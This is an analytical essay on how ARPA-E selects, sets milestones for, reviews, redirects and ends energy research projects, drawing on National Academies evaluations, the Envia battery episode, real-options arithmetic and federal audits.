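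The 2026 review suggests that measuring only what awardees achieve may miss part of the benefit. According to Grist, it found that around 40 percent of ARPA-E grants led other companies to try to replicate a technology after a startup had shown it was feasible. A project could fail as a business and still have this value, which none of Goldstein and Kearney's measures would capture.

### A trial that would settle it

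Buck (2022), in *Advice for New Scientific Funders (ARPA-H, ARIA, NSF TIP, etc.)*, urges new agencies to "create variation" in how they fund research so that they can later tell what worked. To learn whether program directors' discretion helps, the most useful variation would be to fund some of the proposals they reject.

Program directors would choose projects as they do now. The agency would then list the demoted proposals, remove any that were illegal or unsafe to fund, and fund a random sample of the rest. Because the sample would be random, its results would show what the demoted proposals could have achieved as a group. Comparing those results with the promoted projects' results would directly measure what the program directors' choices gained or lost.

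A director might neglect a project they had wanted to reject, so other directors should manage both groups without knowing how each project was selected. This seems feasible, since most ARPA-E projects change director anyway. Outside experts who also don't know how each project was selected could judge the results after five and ten years.

The cost depends on how small a difference the agency wants to detect. The table assumes that 42 percent of promoted projects lead to a patent application, that demoted ones do so less often, and that the agency wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. It also assumes as many promoted projects as demoted ones, and the agency would fund the promoted projects anyway.

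| True gap | Demoted proposals to fund | Cost at $2.4 million each | Cost at $500,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 80 | $190 million | $40 million |
| 10 points | 360 | $860 million | $180 million |

ARPA-E turned down roughly 200 demoted proposals in its focused programs from 2009 to 2015, so it could have found 80 for the smaller trial. The larger trial would have taken more than a decade even if the agency had funded every demoted proposal. A funder that makes many small awards could learn much faster. The money would still pay for research that reviewers had rated highly.

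The agency could also fund a random sample of the low-scoring proposals that program directors had rejected. If the promoted projects did no better than these, the directors' choices among low-scoring proposals would have been no better than random selection.

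## Setting milestones and reviewing them each quarter

The milestones a team negotiates with its program director become part of the award agreement. ARPA-E tells teams in its program on burying power lines that "milestones are how your project is assessed" (*GOPHURRS Technical Project Management Aspects*, slides, 2024).

### Negotiating before the work starts

ARPA-E's sample schedule for award negotiations lasts 100 days. The agency arranges a first discussion of the budget and milestones on day 3, and the team and program director settle the tasks and technical milestones by day 30, so they have about a month to plan research that may run for three years.

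The team has a reason to ask for easy milestones, because it could lose the award if it misses them. It also usually knows more than the program director about how hard the work will be. But the director has read competing proposals aimed at the same target and so has some idea of what other teams think they can do, and the team can't start spending ARPA-E's money until it has an agreement.

ARPA-E's technology-to-market adviser negotiates a separate set of milestones for finding customers and investors. Small companies, especially those that came out of university research, told the National Academies that the adviser's help worked well, while companies experienced in selling products found little value in it. The Academies' 2017 committee worried that a team with an early-stage technology might have to spend time looking for investors before it knew whether the technology worked, and suggested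 making full market plans optional.

### What a milestone should contain

In a template for project plans outside ARPA-E, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) accepts two kinds of milestones: progress measures, which can simply be activities, and specific, measurable technical results. Solid Power, a battery company with an award from another of the department's offices, had both. It had to secure its raw materials and equipment, and to make an anode that stored at least 1,500 milliamp-hours of charge per gram. Buying equipment on time matters, but a team can do it without learning anything about whether its idea works.

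The U.S. Department of Energy's *Phase II Go/No Go Milestones and Technical Metrics Template*, for small-business awards, has columns for the month due, the quantity to measure, the value that counts as success, the measurement method and the verification method. A hypothetical battery milestone covering all five might read: "By month 18, five cells from two production batches store at least 350 watt-hours per kilogram when fully discharged over three hours, and at least 280 after 200 such cycles, as measured by an outside laboratory."

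Teams can easily overlook how much the measuring method matters. *Development of High Energy Density Lithium Batteries* (Lopez and Sinkula, 2019) describes a silicon and graphene anode that Argonne National Laboratory made for Envia Systems, one of the BEEST teams. After 75 cycles, the anode still stored about 900 milliamp-hours per gram, close to the project's target of 1,000. But the test electrode held only about 1 milligram of material per square centimeter, and a cell with enough energy for a car would have needed 2 to 5 milligrams. Thin electrodes tend to last longer in tests, so a milestone that specified only the capacity would have made the anode look nearly finished.

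Cadenza Innovation's *Novel Low Cost and Safe Lithium-Ion Electric Vehicle Battery* (2018), the final report on a four-year ARPA-E award, lists four key technical milestones. Cadenza was trying to build a large car battery out of 24 small units in one case without letting a fire in one unit spread to the others.

| Milestone | What Cadenza did |
|---|---|
| Develop a ceramic housing for the units | Tested three basic materials and chose one that absorbs heat when a unit overheats |
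| Show that the housing stops a failure from spreading | Made one of the 24 units overheat, using a built-in short circuit in one test and a nail in another |
| Design and validate complete batteries | Developed versions with capacities of 83 and 100 amp-hours |
| Test the battery in a car | Built it into a Fiat 500e |

The milestone on spreading failures is the best of the four because it has a named test and leaves little room for argument. Cadenza opened the batteries after the test and found that only one unit had burned. But the company ran this test on a first-generation design and was still checking the full product's safety when it wrote the report. It also reported meeting the program's cost target of $125 per kilowatt-hour, based on a cost model rather than actual production costs.

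Missing a go/no-go milestone can end a project, not just change its plan, so the milestone should early on test an assumption that the rest of the project depends on. Putting Cadenza's battery in a car would have had little point if fire could spread through the battery. The Energy Department's small-business template puts these milestones at month 9, when a three-year project that spends $2.4 million evenly would have used $600,000.

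### What happens at a quarterly review

According to Law Insider's *Review Meetings*, ARPA-E's award terms require the lead researcher to attend review meetings, and the agency decides how often to hold them. Before each meeting, the team submits a written assessment of its own progress. ARPA-E tells teams to "show us that you met your milestones; don't just say that you did", and 10 to 15 of the assessment's roughly 15 to 20 pages are supporting data. The rest covers milestones due or overdue, the main risks to later ones, and spending.

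The meeting can take place by video or at the team's laboratory. Most of the time is spent discussing each milestone that is due or overdue. The team then presents early progress on later milestones, its contacts with industry, and any problems that might require a change of direction. Program directors sometimes contact teams between these meetings. In SWITCHES, a program on high-power electronics, the National Academies found that ARPA-E's staff had at least 10 contacts a year with each project, including calls and site visits.

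Program directors and their technical staff try to find out what a team has learned, and why it missed any milestones. Suppose a team promised a battery cell with 350 watt-hours per kilogram by month 18 but has reached only 320. If a supplier delivered faulty material, the director might allow another three months. If the experiments suggest the chemistry can't exceed 330, more time won't help. The director could lower the target if 330 would still be useful, or delete the milestone and have the team work on something else.

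A director may also make the plan harder for a team that meets its milestones easily. If the same team reached 350 by month 12, the director might raise its next target or bring the date forward. This makes good use of the remaining money, but it also gives teams a reason to hold back good results, since reporting them early would make their next task harder.

This may not be much of a problem at ARPA-E. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that the agency changed projects, especially their length, more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. If the same is true of milestones, a team that does well has less reason to fear a harder target. But ARPA-E may then be leaving some successful teams with targets that are too easy.

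After the review, ARPA-E sends the team its own assessment of each milestone, warning that it is "not always a carbon copy" of the team's. Technical contractors prepare this feedback. The power-line program has four technical contractors, three contractors who handle contracts and invoices, one program director and one technology-to-market adviser. A funder without such contractors would probably have to give each director fewer projects.

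### How often milestones change

The National Academies found that at least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted while they ran. This happened less than once a year on average in 28 percent of projects, and at least once a year in another 17 percent.

The true share is probably higher, because ARPA-E's database recorded only the creation and deletion of milestones. If a director lowered a target from 350 to 320 or moved a deadline by six months, the database might show no change. This seems inconsistent with the committee's statement that staff "rigorously documented and tracked" changes to milestones in SWITCHES. Perhaps that program kept better records than others, or kept them outside the database.

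We can't tell from these numbers whether the changes improved the research. A project's milestones may never change because the plan was excellent or because the program director paid little attention, and they may change every few months because the team is learning quickly or because it is drifting. The committee noted that finding out would require a comparison group and a record of why each milestone changed. A comparison group would be difficult to create, but writing down the reason for a change takes a few minutes. A funder could also judge each finished project against both its original and its revised milestones.

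### What the status ratings reveal

Every quarter the program director rates the project green, yellow or red on technical progress, cost, schedule and overall performance. In 2015, ARPA-E added a rating for progress toward the market. Green means the project is on track, and yellow means it is behind but can probably recover. In the data the National Academies used, red meant the project had missed important go/no-go milestones and might not recover. ARPA-E's 2024 slides define red more broadly, as being far behind or unlikely to meet the project's final targets.

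Program directors rated 55 percent of project-quarters green overall, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red. But 39 percent of projects had at least one red quarter, and only 9 percent stayed green throughout.

The National Academies also calculated how often a rating changed from one quarter to the next:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
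| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A red project has a 34 percent chance of a better rating the next quarter. If that chance stays the same, a red spell lasts about three quarters on average (1 ÷ 0.34). Recovery usually passes through yellow. A red project that is still running a year later has a 28 percent chance of being green, 46 percent of being yellow and 26 percent of being red, calculated by applying the table four times.

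Combining the table with the overall shares gives about 15 downgrades for every 10 upgrades, which makes sense if most projects start green, when few milestones are due, and run into trouble later. Green projects slip to yellow as often as yellow ones rise to green (21 percent of the time), and there are more green projects. The committee wrote that improvements were relatively more likely than declines, which is true for yellow projects but not for all projects together.

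These rates probably overstate how often projects recover. The table covers only projects that continued into another quarter, so a project that ARPA-E ended while it was rated red doesn't count as a failure to recover. Nearly all the projects that ARPA-E ended early had a final rating of red.

A larger problem is that program directors can also relax the milestones they rate projects against, and the table doesn't distinguish ratings that rose for this reason from real recoveries. A director who chose a project over the reviewers' objections might be slow to admit that the reviewers were right. Contractors help prepare the feedback, but they work for the same program.

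There is still a good argument for letting directors rate their own projects. They know the work best, and a strict rule would produce misleading ratings for some teams. The committee gave the example of a lead researcher who falls ill for a few months. ARPA-E let some projects continue after several red quarters in a row, and they later improved and ran to full term. The ratings seem useful for deciding which projects need attention, but they are poor evidence of whether active project management works. A funder who wanted to test that would need someone outside the program to rate a sample of projects against their original milestones.

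### What milestones cost a team

Besides the quarterly technical reports, teams file quarterly financial reports and an annual list of their equipment. They must submit plans for handling data and intellectual property within six weeks of the award, and final reports within 120 days of its end. Companies also need a yearly audit.

If a team spends a combined 60 hours preparing for each quarterly review, it will spend 720 hours over a three-year project. At $100 an hour, that is $72,000, or 3 percent of a $2.4 million award. For a two-year award of $500,000, the same preparation would cost $48,000, or almost 10 percent. The 60 hours is a guess, but if it is roughly right, a funder making small awards should probably hold fewer reviews or ask for shorter reports.

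Milestones can also narrow what a team works on. ARPA-E tells teams to emphasize data on current and upcoming milestones over "secondary efforts underway in your labs". This keeps reports short, but it can leave out unexpected results, which may be the most valuable thing a high-risk project produces. Envia and Argonne stopped work on their silicon and graphene anode despite promising early data because they doubted they could scale it up before the project ended. Lopez and Sinkula thought the anode deserved more fundamental study. Dropping it may well have been right for a project with a deadline, but the decision shows how milestones push teams toward the work that is closest to ready.

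### Envia's record battery

In February 2012, ARPA-E's director announced at the agency's annual summit that Envia had set a world record for the energy stored in a rechargeable lithium-ion battery. Envia said its cell stored 400 watt-hours per kilogram, roughly twice as much as existing ones, and that a Navy laboratory in Crane, Indiana, had confirmed this.

The Navy had measured between 378 and 418 watt-hours per kilogram, but according to Quartz's *The mysterious story of the battery startup*, it had put the cell through only 22 cycles by then. The evidence that the cells lasted longer came from Envia Systems, whose press release said that similar cells had run for more than 300 cycles in its own laboratories and that Crane would test this too.

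Crane's next report, in June 2012, covered 409 cycles of another cell of the same type:

| Cycle | Watt-hours per kilogram |
|---|---|
| First three | 378 to 426 |
| 25th | 290 |
| 100th | 266 |
| 300th | 237 |
| 409th | 222 |

So the cell had stored about 400 watt-hours per kilogram and had lasted more than 300 cycles, but it hadn't done both at once. Jeff Dahn, a battery researcher at Dalhousie University, told Quartz that the claim was technically true but that many people had assumed the record held for all 300 cycles.

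Part of the sudden drop after the third cycle may have come from the way Crane tested the cell. Envia's final figures were 430 watt-hours per kilogram when it discharged the cell over 20 hours, and 390 over three hours. If Crane then used only 80 percent of the cell's capacity in each cycle, as Envia's durability target specified, a reading of 390 would fall to about 312 without damage to the cell. This would also fit Envia's statement that its cells lost a fifth of their energy in nearly 200 cycles, because a fifth less than 312 is about 250, and Crane measured slightly under 250 at the 200th cycle.

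Even on this more favorable reading, the cells fell well short on durability. The California Energy Commission had co-funded the work. Its energy target was originally 300 watt-hours per kilogram and rose to 400 during the project, and its target for cycle life was 500 cycles. Envia's cells came close to the higher energy target but lasted less than half the target number of cycles. Lopez and Sinkula, both of Envia, nevertheless wrote of "the achievement of the program goal" in their final report to the commission.

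General Motors had much less room to reinterpret the results. In November 2012 it agreed to license Envia's technology for a car that could travel 200 miles on a charge. The two companies then spent two days writing quarterly milestones, and GM would pay $2 million for each quarter in which Envia met them. By October 2013, Envia had to deliver a working battery that stored about 350 watt-hours per kilogram and lasted 1,000 cycles.

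GM's engineers reported in February 2013 that they couldn't reproduce the results announced at the summit. At the first quarterly meeting, GM gave Envia another three months. Sujeet Kumar, Envia's chief technology officer, told Quartz that the company could reach 315 watt-hours per kilogram on time, or perhaps 350 if GM waited six months to a year longer. An ARPA-E program director might reasonably have accepted either, since both would have improved on existing batteries. But GM had a car to launch in 2016, and it canceled the contract in August.

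Envia later said it had meant the cell only as a proof of concept, but Kumar had described it as more than that at the time of the announcement. Envia had also presented the silicon anode as its own technology, though it had bought anode material from Shin-Etsu, a Japanese supplier. Envia replied that this was raw material and that ARPA-E had known about it. GM said it didn't care who made the anode as long as the battery worked, but Envia couldn't repeat its earlier results even with the purchased material.

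Envia may never have known the cause either. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why We Don't Have Battery Breakthroughs* (2015), the company had found, by trial and error, a combination of coatings that seemed to stabilize its other electrode, but did not know why it worked. The record might have depended on a contaminant in one batch of a supplier's material.

Independent testing did not catch this, because Crane tested cells that Envia had made and sent to it. Such a test can confirm that those cells perform well, but not that anyone can make more of them. A milestone could have required Envia to build a second batch from fresh materials, or to have another laboratory build cells from its instructions. If the record did depend on a contaminant, either test would probably have exposed the problem before GM signed.

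## Redirecting, shrinking and ending projects

General Motors canceled Envia's contract because it needed a particular battery by a particular date. ARPA-E mainly wants to learn whether a technology is worth pursuing, so it can afford to be more flexible. When a project falters, the program director has several possible responses:

| Response | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The cause is temporary, such as a late delivery | Paying for more months of a failing project |
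| Change the approach | Another route to the goal looks possible | The team may know little about the new route |
| Change partners or staff | The idea is sound but the team lacks a skill | New people need time to learn the project |
| Cut the budget or time | Only part of the work still looks worthwhile | What remains may be too small to prove anything |
| End the award | Further results wouldn't justify the cost | The idea might have worked |

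The National Academies describe ARPA-E's program directors as making suggestions about partners and staff. A team may find these suggestions hard to refuse, since the program director can also recommend ending its award.

### Ending two projects in SWITCHES

The SWITCHES program shows how a director can end projects without giving up on a technology. ARPA-E funded 14 teams to make high-power transistors from materials other than silicon. Eleven worked on gallium nitride, two on diamond and one on silicon carbide. About half designed transistors, and the rest tried to make better crystals to build them on.

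ARPA-E's staff called a change in a team's milestones a "pivot", and they canceled two of the 14 projects within two years. The National Academies took this as a sign of "robust and active oversight". The canceled projects were probably those of Fairfield Crystal and Soraa, the only two listed as ending in 2015, but the list doesn't distinguish canceled projects from ones that were planned to be short.

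If so, the program lost less than a reader would infer from the number alone. Both companies were making gallium nitride crystals, and so were Kyma and Six Point, whose projects continued. Soraa was also a partner in Kyma's project and in one led by Avogy, so ending its own award didn't remove its expertise from the program. A director who funds several routes to the same target can end one more easily than a director who funds only one team.

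A team can also drop an approach and keep its award, as Envia did when it and Argonne abandoned their silicon and graphene anode. Redirecting a team preserves its equipment and experience, but it also lets a director avoid admitting that a project has failed, so it is easy to overuse.

### What the option to stop is worth

In economics, a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to expand, shrink or abandon an investment after learning more about it. Suppose a funder has $30 million, and each project costs $1 million a year for three years. If the funder pays for every project in full, it can afford 10. If it stops six in ten after the first year, the average project costs $1.8 million ($1 million, plus a 40 percent chance of another $2 million), so the funder can start about 16 with the same budget.

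Starting more projects only helps if the funder can tell after a year which ones to stop. Suppose one project in five would succeed if it ran to the end. Funding 10 in full would produce two successes on average. Starting 16 and stopping six in ten would produce:

| Share of would-be successes stopped by mistake | Expected successes |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 |
| 25% | 2.4 |
| 40% | 1.9 |
| 60% (stopping at random) | 1.3 |

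Stopping projects at random is worse than never stopping any, because the funder pays for the first year of many projects it doesn't finish. To do better than never stopping any, it has to stop fewer than about four in ten of the projects that would have succeeded. This threshold depends on how much the funder spends before deciding, but not on how rare success is. If the first stage cost $2 million of the $3 million, the threshold would fall to about two in ten. That is a good argument for early go/no-go milestones, although there is less evidence at an early review.

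ARPA-E couldn't start all 16 projects at once, because it sets aside each project's full cost at the beginning. With $30 million, it would start 10. Stopping six of them after a year would free $12 million, enough for four more, and stopping some of those would pay for one or two others. ARPA-E would reach the same total over several years if it could reuse the money.

The option to stop can also make a risky project worth starting. Suppose a project has a 10 percent chance of producing something worth $25 million. Its expected value is $2.5 million, less than the $3 million it would cost to fund in full. But if a review after one year, when $1 million has been spent, has a 60 percent chance of showing that the idea can't work, the expected cost falls to $1.8 million and the project is worth trying. Program directors who can stop projects therefore have more reason to fund proposals that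 reviewers considered unlikely to succeed.

More uncertainty doesn't always make the option more valuable. The National Academies cite Dixit and Pindyck, who found that uncertainty increases the value of flexibility, and Huchzermeier and Loch, who found that it can reduce the value of an R&D option. Both findings can hold because flexibility only helps with uncertainty that is resolved before the decision. A year of testing can show that a battery fails after 50 cycles, but not what competing batteries will cost in a decade.

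The dissertation *Methods for Employing Real Options Models to Mitigate Risk* applied this reasoning to European carbon capture and storage projects. In its models, a public funder reduced its risk by holding a competition in several stages instead of committing all the money at the start. This supports funding in stages, but the funder in the models makes the best available choice at each stage, and real officials may not.

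### How often ARPA-E ends projects

The National Academies' 2017 report says that ARPA-E ended 25 of "440 completed projects" early, or about 6 percent. But the same chapter says that only 234 of the 471 projects started by the end of 2015 had finished, so the 440 can't all have been complete by then. Most likely, the 440 were the projects that had been through at least one quarterly review, including those still running, and the other 31 had only just started.

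On that reading, 6 percent is too low, because some of the running projects would later fail. Dividing the 25 by the 234 finished projects gives 11 percent, which is probably too high. A project that ARPA-E ends after a year is counted as finished sooner than one that runs for three, so a young agency's finished projects include too many early failures. The true rate was probably between the two figures. The SWITCHES rate, two in 14, was a little above this range, but with so few projects the difference could easily be chance.

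ARPA-E seldom ended a project, even after a poor rating. If the share of projects with at least one red quarter, 39 percent, also holds for the 440 projects, about 170 of them had a red quarter, and ARPA-E ended at most one in seven of those. It used its option to expand projects more than its option to abandon them. The average project gained half a year and $0.2 million, or about 9 percent of the average award.

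This sits awkwardly with how people describe the agency. In its budget request for fiscal 2027, the Department of Energy credits strict milestones with allowing "rapid reprioritization" of money toward the most promising technologies. Physics Today's *ARPA-E can’t reach the promised land alone* reports that a manager can quickly end a project that fails to progress. Schick, one of the authors of the 2017 review, told Inside Climate News that stopping on learning that something can't be done is not a failure, but "It's a failure if you keep going." Either very few ARPA-E projects reached that point, or the agency kept some going anyway. (These figures end in 2015, so ARPA-E may have become stricter since.)

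There are innocent explanations for the low rate. Changing a milestone is often a better response to bad news than ending the award. Ending a project with six months left also saves little money, and the project will stop at its fixed end date anyway. For example, ARPA-E funded 15 projects in a 2010 program on carbon capture, and the department's Office of Fossil Energy chose to support three after reviewing the results. The other 12 didn't have to be formally terminated to lose their federal support.

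A less innocent explanation is that program directors are reluctant to give up on projects they chose. Setting aside a project's full cost in advance may make this worse, because the director can continue a weak project without asking for new money. A funder could counter this by having directors compare each struggling project with the best proposal they could fund instead.

### Do cuts cause poor results?

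In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney used ARPA-E's internal data to study staff decisions to abandon projects or to shrink or expand their budgets or timelines. Staff changed projects frequently. They responded more strongly to poor performance than to good, which suggests that ARPA-E used active management mostly to limit its losses.

This is compatible with the average project gaining time and money, because an extension can be a response to poor performance, such as when a team that is behind schedule needs another six months to finish. Many extensions were probably closer to this than to a reward for success, and the averages fit that explanation. An award of $2.3 million spread over three years pays for about $380,000 of work every six months, so an extra $200,000 is only about half of what a team would normally spend in the time it gained.

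Limiting losses may be the wrong priority for an agency that hopes a few great successes will make up for many failures. If one project in 50 is worth more than the other 49 combined, giving it enough money matters more than saving some on the rest. ARPA-E now has a separate program for this, SCALEUP, which helps earlier awardees get their technologies ready for the market. According to Lowry, the National Academies' 2026 review recommended that Congress raise SCALEUP's funding from roughly $40 million a year to $120 million.

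Goldstein and Kearney also found that projects with a shortened timeline or a reduced budget were less likely to produce short-term research outputs, such as publications or patents, than other projects that ended up at a similar size. For example, they would compare a $3 million project that ARPA-E cut to $1.5 million with one whose final budget was also about $1.5 million. Comparing projects by final size matters because a smaller project would be expected to produce less anyway.

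The most likely reason is that the cut projects were already doing worse than the others before the cuts, since Goldstein and Kearney found that staff responded to poor performance. If so, the cuts saved money that would have produced little.

But the cuts may also have reduced output. A team with three years of funding might spend the first year building equipment and plan to publish in the third. If its program director shortens the project to 18 months, the team has paid for the equipment but has little time to use it. If the team had known about the shorter deadline from the start, it would have planned a smaller experiment. If this is the main reason for the lower output, halving a project could be worse than leaving it alone or ending it.

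The comparison can't separate these explanations, because final size doesn't measure how well a project was going before the cut. A better study would compare projects that were doing equally well beforehand but had stricter or more lenient program directors. Most projects change director at least once, often for reasons unrelated to the research, so some of the variation in strictness is close to random. But there were only about 25 terminations, so the study would have to focus on changes to timelines and budgets, which are more common.

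Kearney's *Essays on managing innovation* (2019) also concludes from ARPA-E's selection data and quarterly reviews that active management reduces risk across a set of projects. The chapter with this finding is joint work based on the same agency's internal data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Whether quarterly reviews discourage exploration

The threat of termination can change what a team tries. In Manso's analysis, rewards for short-term results and strict rules for ending failing projects work well for small improvements to a known technology, but not for exploration, which needs time and tolerance of failure.

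A simplified example shows why. A team has two rounds of experiments. A familiar method works half the time. A new method has a 35 percent chance of working every time, and otherwise never works. The team can try the new method first and go back to the familiar one if it fails. Its expected number of successes depends on how the funder treats a failure in the first round:

| Team's choice | Funder tolerates failure | Failure ends the award |
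|---|---|---|
| Familiar method in both rounds | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| New method first | 1.03 | 0.70 |

The team has a small reason to explore under a tolerant funder, but does better with the familiar method under a strict one. A longer horizon also favors exploring. With three rounds, the new method would yield 1.05 successes to the familiar method's 0.88 even under the strict rule, because the team would have longer to benefit if it worked.

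ARPA-E's formal system looks closer to the strict rule, but only a few milestones are go/no-go, and the agency usually lets struggling projects continue. This is fairly close to what Manso recommends. A three-year project has about 12 quarterly reviews. If bad luck gave a sound project a 5 percent chance of missing its milestones at each review, and any miss ended the project, it would have a 46 percent chance of being stopped early. The low termination rate may therefore be a strength for exploratory work, even though it saves less money than the real options argument implies.

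But teams decide what to propose before they know how lenient their program director will be. If they believe the agency's talk of strict milestones, some will propose safer work, and the agency will get the drawbacks of a strict rule without the savings from enforcing it. ARPA-E could reduce this problem by telling teams how rarely it ends projects and why.

A funder can also end work on a failed approach and keep funding the team that tried it. In the example, the funder lets the team return to the familiar method after the new one fails. Redirection lets a real project change course in the same way, so quarterly reviews are compatible with exploration as long as a failed experiment usually leads to a new plan. This works less well for a company whose only product is the approach that failed.

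*Optimal Project Management* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a model of a funder who has to motivate a team to work hard. The funder ends the project if progress falls below a fixed cutoff. Because the team's interests differ from the funder's, the best available contract sets that cutoff higher than would otherwise be ideal, so the funder abandons more projects. ARPA-E's frequent contact with its teams may reduce this problem, because a director who can see that a team worked hard but the chemistry failed has less need to use termination as a threat.

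In the same model, the best contract can be a single payment made when the project succeeds or ends, with the amount depending on the project's history. ARPA-E instead pays teams' invoices as they come in, so a team that reports a fatal problem early may lose the rest of its budget. A funder could reduce this loss by letting such a team keep three months of funding to write up its results. On a three-year award of $2.4 million, that would cost $200,000. The write-ups would also serve another of the 2026 review's recommendations, that ARPA-E do more to share lessons from projects that missed their milestones.

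Funders of ordinary grants can also penalize risk, even if they never end a grant early. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that funders renewed risky research grants at markedly lower rates than less risky ones, and that the penalty was larger for novel areas of research and for novice investigators. Scientists who expect this have a reason to choose safer projects from the start. ARPA-E's early reviews should therefore be compared with a system in which funders also judge projects, but wait until renewal to do so.

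### The legal means of ending an award

According to the National Academies, ARPA-E's governing law gives program directors the "authority and obligation" to recommend ending failing projects. A program director who keeps extending a hopeless project is therefore arguably neglecting a legal duty.

ARPA-E can also penalize an awardee without ending its award. Its awardees are subject to the general federal rules on noncompliance (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2026), which let an agency withhold payments, refuse to cover particular costs, or suspend or terminate all or part of an award. An awardee that breaks the terms can also forfeit its rights to inventions it made with the money, which could hurt a startup far more than losing the last year of a grant.

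The federal rules require the agency to give written notice of a termination, with its reasons, and to let an awardee accused of noncompliance object and submit evidence. The team can argue that it met the milestone, that the agency measured the result incorrectly, or that the agency should still pay for commitments the team made before the notice and couldn't cancel. It would have a harder time arguing that the milestone was unreasonable, because it agreed to the milestone before accepting the award. Teams therefore have their own reasons to want milestones that specify exactly how to measure success, since a vague milestone makes it easier for the program director to be unfair as well as lenient.

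These powers aren't unique to ARPA-E. The department's much larger Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy adopted go/no-go decisions and cooperative agreements it could terminate. Danielson, who had directed the BEEST program, took charge of that office in 2012 but chose not to reorganize it on ARPA-E's model.

An agency may also want to end an award for reasons other than the team's performance. Federal rules have allowed this when an award no longer serves the agency's priorities and its terms permit termination on that ground. After the department's mass cancellations in 2025, Congress used the 2026 appropriations to bar it from ending awards for that reason, according to the EFI Foundation (2026). EFI Foundation's *Modernizing American Energy Innovation* (2025) describes a lawsuit by awardees, the City of Saint Paul and several nonprofits, who argued that the cancellations violated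 the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process and punished speech in violation of the First. A team that ARPA-E stopped for missing a go/no-go milestone would struggle to make either argument unless it could show that the agency had excused similar failures by teams it favored.

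## Answering to auditors

ARPA-E has to account for its decisions to the Energy Department's Inspector General, who audits from within the department, and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. Since 2011 they have published at least seven audits covering ARPA-E.

Auditors can check whether an agency has written procedures and follows them, whether awardees spent the money as the rules allow, and whether anyone recorded the reasons for a decision. They can't tell whether the decision was wise. Suppose a program director funds a proposal that reviewers ranked 30th. An auditor can confirm that the call for proposals allowed this and that the director's reasons are on file, but not that it was a better choice than the proposal ranked fifth. That is a technical question, and even the project's result won't settle it, since good bets often fail. The National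 Academies did examine how well ARPA-E's methods work, but in evaluations rather than audits.

### Choosing projects

The first audit was the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2011). The auditors examined whether ARPA-E had the safeguards it needed to spend $400 million of stimulus money. They read 47 applications from the first four calls, along with the reviewers' comments, and visited three awardees. They concluded that ARPA-E had set and applied selection criteria that suited its mission. This is only mildly reassuring about discretion, because criteria such as impact and technical merit could justify almost any choice among plausible proposals.

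GAO's *Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy Could Benefit from Information on Applicants' Prior Funding* (2012) dealt more directly with program directors' discretion. All 20 applications GAO read addressed the four selection criteria, and reviewers had regularly scored them. But program directors said they could also weigh other considerations, and several focused on impact and technical merit. GAO didn't object to either practice.

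GAO also described how program directors used their discretion over budgets, which comparisons of scores don't show. They cut the requested budget by at least 5 percent for 31 of the first 121 projects, saving $59 million, or about $1.9 million per project. One team asked for nearly $5 million to demonstrate a way of storing electricity at almost full scale, and its program director cut this to $750,000 for a smaller-scale test. Another director cut a carbon capture team's initial funding by over 60 percent until the team could show that its approach worked.

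GAO's main concern was whether ARPA-E paid for work that private investors would have funded anyway. GAO interviewed 22 of the 33 applicants that ARPA-E would have funded with more money. Only two had since raised venture capital for very similar work, and four had found government or nonprofit funding. GAO took this as a sign that most such projects couldn't rely on private money. But only five of the 22 had asked private investors, so two successes is less discouraging than it first appears. The other 17 may have expected a refusal. Venture capital firms told GAO that they generally want a product within three years, and most of the 22 applicants thought they needed longer.

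GAO identified 18 awardees that already had private investors. Most of these awardees hadn't explained why their investors wouldn't pay for the proposed project. GAO recommended that ARPA-E give applicants a sample explanation, ask for letters from investors, and check applicants' funding in a venture capital database. ARPA-E agreed and, according to GAO, had acted on all three recommendations within about ten weeks. GAO also reported that program directors would check the database before recommending an award.

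Congress also used the audits to question the agency. On the day GAO released its report, the House Science, Space, and Technology Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight held a hearing on it and the 2011 audit (*A Review of the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy*, 2012). GAO's findings helped ARPA-E at the hearing. Physics Today (2012) reported that they contradicted some Republican committee members' argument that the agency funded work the private sector would have paid for.

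A decade later, GAO's *Agency Has Practices for Avoiding Duplication and Involving Stakeholders* (2022) examined how ARPA-E avoids repeating other offices' research. GAO picked six programs that might overlap with work elsewhere in the department. In the program on floating wind turbines, reviewers found possible overlap in three of 25 proposals. The review board advised against funding one and recommended the other two only if they dropped the overlapping work. GAO made no recommendations. It noted that program directors are responsible for considering every reviewer's scores and comments. A director can meet that duty by reading a harsh review and then disregarding it.

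### Monitoring and ending projects

The 2011 audit's most important finding about discretion was that ARPA-E had no written policy on how to verify go/no-go milestones, on what grounds to continue or end a project, or who could decide. By then about 30 percent of its awards had been running for at least a year. ARPA-E replied that staff verified the milestones at quarterly reviews. The auditors still wanted a written procedure, because program directors stay only a few years and their successors might apply different standards.

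An ARPA-E official explained that the agency had concentrated on awarding its stimulus money before a September 2010 deadline. ARPA-E accepted all five of the auditors' recommendations and said it had drafted a termination policy, which was under review.

*Management of Selected Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy Projects* (2014), an audit by the DOE Office of Inspector General, examined eight awardees to see whether ARPA-E managed their projects well, and its findings were mostly favorable. Program directors had visited teams every other quarter, as agency policy required, and held web conferences in between. One of the eight projects had ended after missing its milestones.

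The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2026) was more critical. It asked whether ARPA-E enforces the rule that awardees substantially manufacture products based on their funded inventions in the United States. Site visits help with this because staff can see where manufacturing happens and may notice inventions that a team hasn't reported. But ARPA-E couldn't document a visit for nine of the 20 awards in the sample. It confirmed that seven had received none, and said that it had visited the other two but had no record of the results. (The auditors picked both samples by judgment, so we can't conclude that monitoring got worse after 2014.)

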